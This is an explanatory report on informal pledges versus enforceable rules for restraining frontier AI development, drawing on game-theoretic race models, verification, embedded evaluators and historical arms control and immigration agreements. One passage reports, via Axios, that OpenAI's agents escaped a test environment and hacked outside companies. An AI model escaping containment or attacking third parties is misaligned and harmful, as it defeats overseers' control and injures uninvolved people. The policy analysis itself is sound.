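# Gentlemen's agreements and enforceable rules for restraining frontier AI development among rival companies and states

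## What separates a gentlemen's agreement from an enforceable rule?

A gentlemen's agreement is an understanding between rivals that relies on their word and self-interest, with no court or agency to enforce it. An enforceable rule is backed by someone who can establish a breach and penalize it. Both are ways to get rivals to refrain from something that each would rather do than watch the others do first. In 2026, AI companies began arguing publicly about how to hold back AI.

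The most important companies here are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, counts four at the top in the United States: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek also train large models. The Chinese developers mostly publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so nobody can recall them afterwards. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The industry already saw the obstacle. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026),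 no lab could risk slowing down alone. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and the leaders of the other three top American developers agreed within a day. Whether they keep their word depends partly on what kind of agreement follows.

### The bargain of 1907–08

The phrase "gentlemen's agreement" appears in British parliamentary records from the early nineteenth century. In the 1890s, American steel and iron companies used it for loose understandings on prices and output, which had no formal organization behind them and no penalty for members who cheated. The classic diplomatic example, an understanding about immigration between the United States and Japan, came later.

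In October 1906 the San Francisco school board ordered Japanese children into a segregated school. Japan, which had just defeated Russia in war, took this as an insult, and President Theodore Roosevelt had no easy way to overrule a local board. According to the Densho Encyclopedia's *Gentlemen's Agreement*, he arranged a trade in which San Francisco readmitted the children and Japan stopped issuing passports to laborers bound for the continental United States, except for returning laborers and the parents, wives and children of those already there. In return, Japan avoided a humiliating exclusion law like the one Congress had passed against the Chinese in 1882. The two governments settled the terms by letter, so Congress never voted on them, and Finkelman (2009), in *Race, Federalism, and Diplomacy*, notes that no official text ever appeared.

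The agreement worked, at least at first. Japanese immigration fell from 30,226 in 1907 to 3,111 in 1909. A looser version from 1900 had failed within two years because it left Hawaii open, and laborers moved on from there to California. After 1910 arrivals climbed again, passing 10,000 in 1918, and some American politicians accused Japan of cheating. *The Japanese Ambassador (Hanihara) to the Secretary of State* put the net gain over fifteen years, arrivals minus departures, at only 8,681. Both figures can be right, and the family exception allowed arrivals to grow without any breach. The governments had a way to check, since the terms printed in Time's *National Affairs* in 1924 include a monthly exchange of migration statistics.

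That year Congress barred Japanese immigration by statute. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes wrote in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Japanese Ambassador (Hanihara)* that the new law would not differ greatly in practice from the old understanding, but that Congress had now decided the matter by law "instead of leaving it to international arrangements." Hughes maintained that the United States had never given up its full liberty of action, and he accepted that Japan was free of its promise from the day the law took effect. No court heard the case and nobody was penalized. But Finkelman treats the affair as the first step in the long decline of relations that ended at Pearl Harbor, though he thinks the later immigration policies did more of the damage.

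### Three properties that come apart

People tend to use the word "binding" to cover three separate things. The first is legal obligation, which means the law requires a party to keep its promise. The second is verification, which means a party or an outsider can check whether another party is keeping the agreement. The third is the consequences of a breach, which may be a fine, retaliation by a rival, or a damaged reputation. An arrangement can have any of these without the others.

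- The Biological Weapons Convention binds its members in law and sends no inspectors.
- The monthly statistics of the US–Japan agreement gave two governments a means of checking a promise that neither was legally bound to keep.
- The diamond industry has systematically rejected state-made law and disciplines its members through its own rules and sanctions, according to research that Raustiala (2005) cites in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*.
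- Allied intelligence services put up with a certain amount of spying on one another, and sanctions mark the limits of their tolerance where no text does. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, uses the United States and Israel as his example.
- A bill before the US Congress would make frontier developers hire licensed auditors, but as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reads the text, nobody could force a company to do what its auditor recommends.

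Scholars of international relations usually formalize this distinction as "hard" and "soft" law. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) scores arrangements on three scales. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly it defines what they must do or avoid. Delegation is how much authority they give third parties to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. Hard law scores high on all three, or at least on obligation and delegation. Most international arrangements fall short of that. The US–Soviet arms control treaties were binding and precise, but delegated little. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was fairly precise and explicitly not binding. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, is imprecise but delegates a lot. Its ban on conspiracies "in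 restraint of trade" is vague, and it works because courts have spent more than a century defining what it covers.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave compliance and punishment off these scales. If their definition of law included obedience, nobody could ask whether making a rule more legal makes people obey it more. They also don't treat hard law as superior. Soft terms are quicker to agree on and easier to revise, and may suit parties whose interests differ. For AI, though, the consequences of a breach are a central part of the question, so their scheme needs a supplement. Raustiala comes closer to what is needed by separating three things: whether an accord is legally binding, how much change it demands, and what machinery it has for monitoring and punishing violations. He also argues that an accord is either legally binding or not, with no degrees in between, and that "soft law"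 is a confusing name for non-binding accords.

His second item is a useful warning, because a promise that requires nothing new is easy to keep. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 legally committed the United States and Russia to nuclear cuts that their presidents had already announced. An AI company may likewise have a perfect record of compliance only because it promised what it was going to do anyway.

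Precision matters because nobody can detect a breach of a rule so general that any conduct satisfies it. But a precise rule is not always stricter. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour and take "slowly" to mean 10 less than usual. A "drive slowly" sign would bring them down to 40, which is slower than a limit of 55 would require.

### What there is to restrain

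Amodei has sketched several levels of agreement that governments might reach, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists them in his order of difficulty. The easiest is a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A duty to test models before release for risks in areas like cybersecurity is harder. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces the next, stronger AI systems, is harder still.

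A halt to training itself would go further than these measures, and is what people usually mean by a "pause". The proposals of 2026 mostly stop short of that and call for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the rate at which capabilities improve without stopping development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that pacing does not mean halting training, only taking adequate time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it. He argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage and could make development a good deal safer. He compares pacing to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. This comparison makes the proposal look stronger than it is, because missiles can be photographed, while a rate of self-improvement has no agreed unit. Martin attributes the preference for pacing over pausing to fatalism within the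 industry, where people assume that someone is bound to invent the technology eventually, so an indefinite pause looks impractical and some slowing looks like the best available option.

These targets also differ in how visible a breach would be. A release is public, but research inside a company happens out of public view, and a dangerous use may come to light only when it does harm.

### From a private word to a treaty

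The instruments available for any of this run roughly from weak to strong.

| Instrument | Legal obligation | How a breach comes to light | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private understanding | None | Only the parties can look | Whatever the other side does in return |
| Unilateral public pledge | Usually none | Staff, press and critics compare words with conduct | Reputation |
| Joint public pledge | Usually none | As above, with rivals watching too | Reputation, and rivals may drop their own promises |
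| Pledge with outside auditors | Usually none | Auditors see inside the company | Reputation, on better evidence |
| Statute with fines | Yes | Mandatory reports, audits, investigations | Fines or court orders |
| Treaty with inspection | Yes, for states | Inspectors report to the parties | Sanctions, retaliation, collapse of the treaty |

The second, third and fourth rows are voluntary commitments, public promises that no law requires anyone to make or keep. American AI policy in 2026 has examples of nearly every row. A federal framework for reviewing frontier models belongs near the top, since companies follow it voluntarily and the public cannot read it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump in September to publish it. A company's safety framework, which publicly states which dangers it tests for and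 what it will do if it finds them, is a unilateral pledge. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a joint pledge.

Amodei put Anthropic in the fourth row when he committed it to hosting embedded evaluators, alone if necessary. These are outside assessors with employee-like access, including office badges and company laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would host them too. Amodei cites bank supervision as the precedent, and bank supervisors do have similar access. But they also have legal authority, while evaluators working under a voluntary pledge are there because the company agreed to it.

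Several American states have already passed frontier AI safety laws. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), from the lawmakers behind three of these laws, called the recent misbehavior of AI agents a "warning shot". Illinois requires outside audits, but according to Transformer the auditors check only whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

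### Firms have a state above them

The last two rows of that table differ more than their order suggests. A statute governs companies, which a government can fine whether or not they consent. Companies can also bind each other through contracts, and courts can fill the gaps when those contracts are incomplete. When Pennzoil believed that Texaco had wrongly displaced it in a deal to acquire Getty Oil, it sued. Lipson cites an estimate that the dispute reduced the two companies' combined value by about $3 billion, some of which they recovered after settling. But government can also obstruct agreements between companies, because antitrust law scrutinizes any deal among competitors to hold back, and Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants would need government help.

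States have nobody in that position. A question that a treaty leaves open stays open until the parties settle it. If one of them cheats, the injured state's main recourse is what lawyers call self-help, which means suspending its own concessions, cutting off aid or taking proportionate reprisals. Most arms control treaties also let a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, and they leave that judgment to the member alone. A nation that signs a treaty still stakes its reputation on a visible promise. Lipson argues that this is why governments so often prefer informal deals, which are quick and quiet, need no ratification and are easier to walk away from. He points out that an informal agreement ended the Cuban missile crisis.

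AI developers compete both within countries and across borders. Congress could impose one rule on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, but the United States cannot fine a laboratory in China for what it trains there, and China cannot fine one in California. Any restraint that covers both countries therefore has to rest on a self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps because breaking it would leave it worse off. Adding penalties to such an agreement may not always strengthen it. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, cite some evidence from private contracting that coercive sanctions crowd out voluntary cooperation.

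## When will rivals keep a promise that nobody enforces?

Whether rivals will keep an agreement that nobody enforces depends on what each would gain by breaking it. Suppose two AI developers each choose between slowing down and racing. If both slow, each gets a payoff of 3, which game theorists call the reward (R). If both race, each gets only 1, the punishment (P), because both have spent money and taken risks without getting ahead. If only one races, it gets 5, the temptation (T), and the other gets 0, the "sucker's payoff" (S).

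| A developer's choice | Its payoff if the rival slows | Its payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Race | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 rather than 3 if the rival slows, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow down doesn't change it, because each company would still do better by breaking its word.

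### Repetition and retaliation

Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can do better. Suppose each developer slows as long as the other does, and races forever after a breach. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. An impatient company has a low δ, and so does a patient one that doubts there will be a next round. Keeping the promise brings 3 every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking it brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

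δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

So a developer that values the next round at least half as much as the present one will keep its word without a court or regulator.

This assumes that the rival notices a breach after one round. If noticing takes k rounds, the cheat collects 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 0.5. For a lag of three rounds, δ has to be about 0.79 or more. At δ = 0.8, a developer whose breach goes unnoticed for three rounds would get 14.8 in total by cheating and 15 by keeping its promise, so it has only a slight incentive to keep it.

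The payoff from racing alone matters even more. If it is 50 instead of 5, δ must be at least 47/49, or about 0.96. A perfectly patient developer would then break its promise if it saw more than about a 4 percent chance that this round was the last. If the winner's lead is completely decisive, the threat of retaliation cannot deter racing, because there is no next round.

Repetition doesn't guarantee restraint even when δ is high enough. If each developer expects the other to race, neither gains by slowing, so a permanent race is stable too. False alarms about cheating can also end an agreement that everyone is keeping. If each round has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, an agreement that ends at the first alarm lasts 20 rounds on average.

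### What a penalty adds

Now suppose a regulator catches a racing developer with probability q and fines it F, so the expected fine is qF. Slowing is the best choice whatever the rival does only if qF exceeds both T − R, which is 2, and P − S, which is 1. If the regulator catches one breach in four, F must be more than 8, which is more than the payoff from winning the race alone. If that payoff were 50, F would have to be more than 188.

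At those odds, a fine between 4 and 8 makes racing worthwhile only if the rival holds back. Each developer therefore wants to do the opposite of the other, as in a game of chicken, and the bolder company wins.

Smaller fines can still help when the game repeats. An expected fine of 1 for the initial breach (F = 4, q = 0.25) lowers the patience needed from 0.5 to about 0.33, because cheating gains less while the rival's retaliation does as much harm as before. In this model, legal penalties reinforce reciprocity. Evidence that sanctions can crowd out voluntary cooperation suggests the opposite, but it concerns motives that these payoffs leave out.

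### When both sides would rather hold back

If two of the numbers are swapped, so that joint restraint brings each developer 5 and racing alone brings 3, the game becomes the assurance game, or stag hunt, named after hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each developer now does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is slowing or racing. Neither is tempted to cheat, but each may still race out of fear that the other will.

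With these payoffs, a developer should slow if it thinks its rival has a better than one in three chance of doing the same. Verification is therefore enough, because a developer that can see its rival has slowed has no reason to race. A penalty could also prevent a race caused by suspicion (at q = 0.25 it would need to be above 4), but it adds little if the two sides can already see what each other is doing.

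Trust gets harder with more rivals. Suppose a single racer is enough to spoil restraint for everyone else. If a developer faces three rivals, each 90 percent likely to hold back, there is a 73 percent chance that all three will. With ten such rivals, the chance falls to 35 percent, barely above the one in three the developer needs.

### Which game the developers describe

Developers' fear of slowing down alone, which Axios called a classic prisoner's dilemma, is also consistent with an assurance game, because slowing alone is the worst outcome in both. The two games differ in what a developer would do if it knew that its rivals had slowed.

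Taken literally, several statements describe an assurance game. Sam Altman said that pacing was "in everyone's interest", and Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." In September, company leaders offered to slow down if others did, which also fits an assurance game. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same offer and then race, because it too wants its rivals to slow down. Conduct is better evidence. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had to pause its own training after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies. OpenAI didn't wait for rivals to pause, but any company might stop for a while after its own security breach.

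Researchers also disagree about which game describes the race. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that label because a prisoner's dilemma requires racing to be the better choice whatever the other side does. Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply a similar argument to states in *The Manhattan Trap*. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on those assumptions, a race makes great-power war and loss of control more likely, so a rational state should prefer joint restraint. They call this a trust dilemma.

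Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, turn the disagreement into a matter of numbers. In their model, two states choose once between pausing and racing. Racing brings extra speed and a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the racer wins. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about whether the technology is feasible, their formulas give these ranges:

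| How bad losing control is, where a safe win is worth 1 | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Only a race (a prisoner's dilemma) |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | A joint pause or a race, depending on trust |
| Above about 8.9 | Only a joint pause |

If the loser gets 30 percent of the value of winning, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8. If racing carries a 5 percent risk instead of 15, the threshold rises to about 2.9. A government that accepts the 15 percent figure is probably in the middle or bottom row, because a threshold of 1.6 is low for an outcome that might include human extinction. A government that sees no real risk of losing control is in the top row.

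*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes close to the opposite conclusion. In this model, a catastrophe harms everyone equally, whoever causes it, so the harm makes no difference when a company compares moving first with moving second. This produces a "suicide region", in which companies deploy as fast as they can even though they expect a net loss. The two models reach different conclusions because they differ on whether one side's restraint makes catastrophe less likely. Roussel and colleagues assume that a winner that pauses is safe, whereas in the suicide region the second mover faces the same chance of total loss whatever it does. The industry's fatalism about an indefinite pause rests on the same reasoning.

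The suicide region disappears if the winner has to share enough of the prize. In the two-developer game with a prize of 50, an even split would give each side 25, far more than the 3 it gets from slowing.

The results of other models mostly reflect their assumptions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) arrives at a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that each side values its lead over its rival above absolute safety. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider two identical countries, exactly one of which will be first to build AI that can replace people at most economic and military tasks. They leave open whether the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risk. If it is, both countries are likely to accelerate. If the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

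### Racing without an agreement

The best-known model of an AI race is a useful baseline because it includes no promises. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams that each have some level of skill and choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. Each team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the top score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

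Teams draw their skill at random from a range that starts at 0. The wider the range, the more skill counts and the less a team gains by cutting corners. The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, skill range 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, otherwise the same | 80% | 83% | 83% |
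| Two teams, enmity 0.5, skill range 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, skill range 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams and more hostility between them raise the risk, although more teams can lower it when each knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate, and two leaders who know they are nearly level do the same to get ahead of each other.

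The top score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so the state that is behind sometimes wins. They call a race "decisive" if small leads in performance produce large differences in the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, so public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive.

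During the missile race of the 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States built its own missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, while the United States had 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Better information might have prevented some of this buildup. On the other hand, the public launch of Sputnik showed Washington that it was close behind, and the space race followed.

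Neither model is an argument against inspection, because the states and teams in them have no agreement to police and can use information only to decide how hard to race. But the results suggest caution about what inspectors report. To check a pause, a rival needs to know that training has stopped, but it may not need to know how close it is to the lead.

### When penalties over-regulate

Unlike the models discussed so far, the one in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) does not assume that less racing is always better. Developers advance through many rounds toward a large prize. Working safely costs money and is slower, but working unsafely risks a setback that wipes out all of a developer's gains. Developers copy whichever strategy has been doing well.

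If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, the formulas give three zones. When the risk of a setback is below about 33 percent, the developers as a group do better by taking the risk. Above about 78 percent, they learn to work safely without intervention. Self-interest leads to unsafe work that leaves the group worse off only between these two levels. A penalty for all unsafe work helps in this middle zone, but in the low-risk zone it suppresses innovation that is beneficial in the model. This harm is greatest when punishment is effective and places little burden on the punisher.

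Han and colleagues propose a voluntary pledge that lets a pair of developers commit to safety. Only a developer that commits and then cheats is punished, either by the other developer or by an outside institution, so one that refuses to commit can take risks openly. At low risk, most developers decline the pledge and race. At intermediate risk, the strategy of committing, complying and punishing cheats spreads. It succeeds because a developer using it works safely only with a partner that has also committed, so holdouts can't exploit its restraint. If punishment is weak, however, some developers sign the pledge and cheat.

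Joining this scheme is voluntary, but the pledge binds whoever joins, so the result supports contracts with sanctions more than it supports gentlemen's agreements. The model also assumes that a setback hurts only the company that took the risk, so the case for leaving low-risk developers alone doesn't carry over to accidents that harm the public. Han and colleagues also concede that nobody may know which zone a technology is in until people have widely adopted it, and by then it may be too late to regulate.

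Experimenters have since had people play similar games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always work safely can expect 59 points each, and two who never do can expect 68, before accounting for the risk of losing everything. Both therefore do better by working safely only if that risk is above about 13 percent. Falling behind drove players to take risks. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gave the same game to AI language models and extended it to more than two companies. The models' strategies were more extreme than people's, which is a reason not to use them as stand-ins for company executives.

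### Pacing when rivals can watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model based on the pacing proposals of September 2026. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

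Three outcomes are possible, depending on how dangerous it is to outrun safety:

- At low risk, pacing cannot last, because either firm would do better by racing whatever the other did.
- At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are stable, and expectations decide between them.
- At high risk, a permanent race is no longer stable, since even a firm whose rival always races gains by pausing for a while.

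Faster safety research and greater patience make pacing easier to sustain. In one intermediate-risk example, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race gets 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. This small gap is enough to keep the race going.

At intermediate risk, the threat of an all-out race can sustain pacing whenever both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing. Unlike the simple game, this one needs no separate test of patience, because the firms watch each other continuously and a cheat gains no head start (a lag of k = 0). Secrecy restores the lag, so when Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide their internal models until release, pacing at intermediate risk survives only if the delay stays below a certain maximum. This is a good argument for embedded evaluators, who can see a model months before the public does. The same result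 means that evaluators can't preserve an agreement between firms that both think the danger is small.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much monitoring a pause between two countries would need. Each country's payoff is 2.5 for a joint pause, 3.2 for a secret advance that goes unanswered, 1.0 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. A country that cheats and is caught in time gets the race payoff, so cheating brings no expected gain if the chance of detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent. This is the same ratio that set the patience threshold in the simple game. Deterrence can therefore work with poor monitoring, but at that detection rate a country that cheats anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

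Monitoring a pause takes more effort the longer it lasts, because both countries keep adding computing power and a secret program launched later would catch up sooner. Gan starts with a follower that is six months behind and would need 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped. After two years of honest compliance, it would need only 5.7 months. Inspectors have to work ever faster, and eventually monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties. In the main example, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months. If the cost doubles, the countries never sign.

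In Gan's model, restraint is harder to sustain between near-equals than between a clear leader and a clear follower. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring at the start. The same difficulty may apply to closely matched American companies, though the model concerns countries.

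The threat to restart the race, the only punishment available, also has to be believable. Danger gives both sides a reason to agree to a pause, but too much danger makes the threat hard to believe. In the most dangerous scenario Gan considers, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A leader that caught its rival cheating would rather wait than restart the race, so the threat would not deter cheating. It becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous.

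Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and notes that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control, so the dates should not be taken as forecasts. The direction of the effects is more believable than their size. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers verification built into AI chips, supports the same general approach, in which the most stable agreement is the one that least increases the first defector's chance of winning. Side payments might also help. *The IAEA Solution* models a self-enforcing pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

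### Outsiders, open weights and misjudged danger

Most of these models have two players, though Armstrong and colleagues allow more. Roussel and colleagues expect that extra states would leave less room for a moratorium. Han and colleagues think their qualitative results would hold with more players, but they tested the pledge only between pairs.

Open-weight models are a harder problem. In the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, a player can go faster or slower, but it can't publish its work for everyone. Publication changes the incentives because retaliation can't undo the release of a model, and because the release speeds up those who are behind, including companies and countries that never promised anything. In Gan's scenario, ideas spreading from the leader account for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, and halving their rate of spread would lengthen the follower's catch-up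 time from 12 months to 14.9. A leader that kept publishing during a slowdown would shorten its own warning time.

Many models also end when one side wins, which assumes that the winner's success removes the danger from everyone else. Gan tests this assumption and finds that a two-year joint pause leaves a 7 percent chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish also ends the risk from the other, but a 79 percent chance if both countries go on to finish their own systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, because each side then benefits less from its own caution.

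Finally, most of the models give both sides the same estimate of the risk, but real rivals may disagree. Suppose two evenly matched states in Roussel and colleagues' model differ on how bad losing control would be. One thinks it would be three times as bad as a safe win is good, and the other thinks it would be equally as bad as a safe win is good. The more worried state would pause if it could count on the other to pause, but the less worried state would race either way, so both race. Inspections would not change this, because they would only confirm that the less worried state is racing. To change the outcome, someone would have to persuade the less worried government that the danger is greater than it thinks, or make racing less attractive to it.

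## How have earlier agreements without penalties fared?

Governments and companies have often promised restraint without giving anyone the power to punish a breach. In theory, such promises last when cheating gains little, when rivals notice it quickly, or when each side would rather hold back anyway. Six arrangements between states and two between companies provide a rough test of this theory. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone are included for contrast because they relied on more than promises.

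| Arrangement | Legally binding? | How others could see a breach | What a breach cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | No | Seismographs and air sampling | The other side resumed testing |
| US and Soviet cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, 1991–92 | No | Each side's own intelligence | Nothing specified |
| Biological Weapons Convention, since 1975 | Yes | Intelligence, defectors, accidents | A complaint to the UN Security Council |
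| US–China pledge on commercial cyber-espionage, 2015 | No | Forensic work on hacked networks | Possible sanctions and indictments |
| INF Treaty, 1987–2019 | Yes | Inspectors until 2001, then intelligence | The other side's withdrawal |
| Montreal Protocol, since 1987 | Yes | Production reports and air sampling | Trade restrictions |
| Responsible Care (chemicals), since 1989 | No | Federal emissions reports | Very little at first |
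| INPO (nuclear power), since 1979 | No | Inspections by fellow operators | Pressure from peers, insurers and a regulator |

### A moratorium anyone could watch

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear testing and asked the other nuclear powers to do the same. It had finished its largest test series up to then only days earlier, so it gave up little by stopping. The announcement put the United States under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, but President Eisenhower first wanted to know whether anyone could detect a secret test. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a detection system was feasible. Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year once talks on a permanent ban began, and from November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all refrained from testing.

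The pause lasted almost three years, while the talks stalled over inspection. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* attributes Soviet resistance to a fear that inspectors would discover how far Moscow had exaggerated its arsenal. The promise weakened at the end of 1959, when Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing and promised only to give notice. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that by early 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to test again because they thought the moratorium was delaying weapons development.

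The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and it broke the moratorium with a test on 1 September. By the end of October it had exploded a bomb of roughly fifty megatons. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet breach, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*.

The nuclear testing moratorium collapsed even though detection and retaliation were about as fast as they could have been. A threat to resume testing deters only a government that prefers a joint pause to open competition. By late August 1961, two weeks after construction of the Berlin Wall began, the Soviet leadership evidently no longer preferred a pause.

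Public alarm about fallout then pushed the three governments into the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but permitted them underground, where they were hardest to detect from abroad. The negotiators avoided the dispute over inspectors by banning only the tests that each side could detect for itself.

### Weapons that neither side wanted to keep

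On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and remove those on its ships and attack submarines. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev made similar pledges for the Soviet Union and added others, including a promise to take 503 intercontinental missiles off alert. The promises were politically but not legally binding, and neither country could verify what the other did, as Corin notes in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*. Yet both countries took thousands of weapons out of service. The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. Koch calls this the largest numerical reduction in so short a time in US history in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*.

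Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, explain why Bush and Gorbachev each wanted to cut nuclear weapons in 1991. In August, plotters had detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to seize power, and the White House worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Bush also had a budget deficit of $200 billion and asked whether military cuts could save money. He intended to go ahead even if Moscow did nothing. Many Soviet officials doubted that the American offer was genuine, but their economy was in crisis, and one internal estimate put the savings from matching it at about 11 billion roubles. Neither president gave up much that he wanted to keep, so the lack of a penalty hardly mattered.

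Sokov and Potter report in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that Gorbachev also proposed a legally binding treaty on tactical nuclear weapons, with verification. The United States was not ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon collapsed. Washington has since accused Russia of keeping some warheads it promised to eliminate. The two sides never exchanged figures, so outsiders have no agreed count to check the accusation against.

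Rivals don't always reciprocate a unilateral step. When Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and offered to extend the halt if the United States joined, the United States kept testing. American officials took the offer for a publicity stunt, partly because he went on television the day after writing privately to President Reagan. Bidgood and Revill still credit the offer with reviving talks that led to a joint verification experiment in 1988. They conclude that rivals are more likely to reciprocate steps that are costly and hard to reverse, especially when both sides are at a similar stage of modernizing their weapons. By that standard, a pause in AI training is a weak signal, since a company can quickly resume the run.

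### A legal ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and within about two years set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian laboratories and factories that hid a much larger weapons program. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the United States voiced its suspicions without result. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, by then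 president of Russia, admitted the violation in 1992, about 17 years after the ban took effect, but no government imposed a formal penalty.

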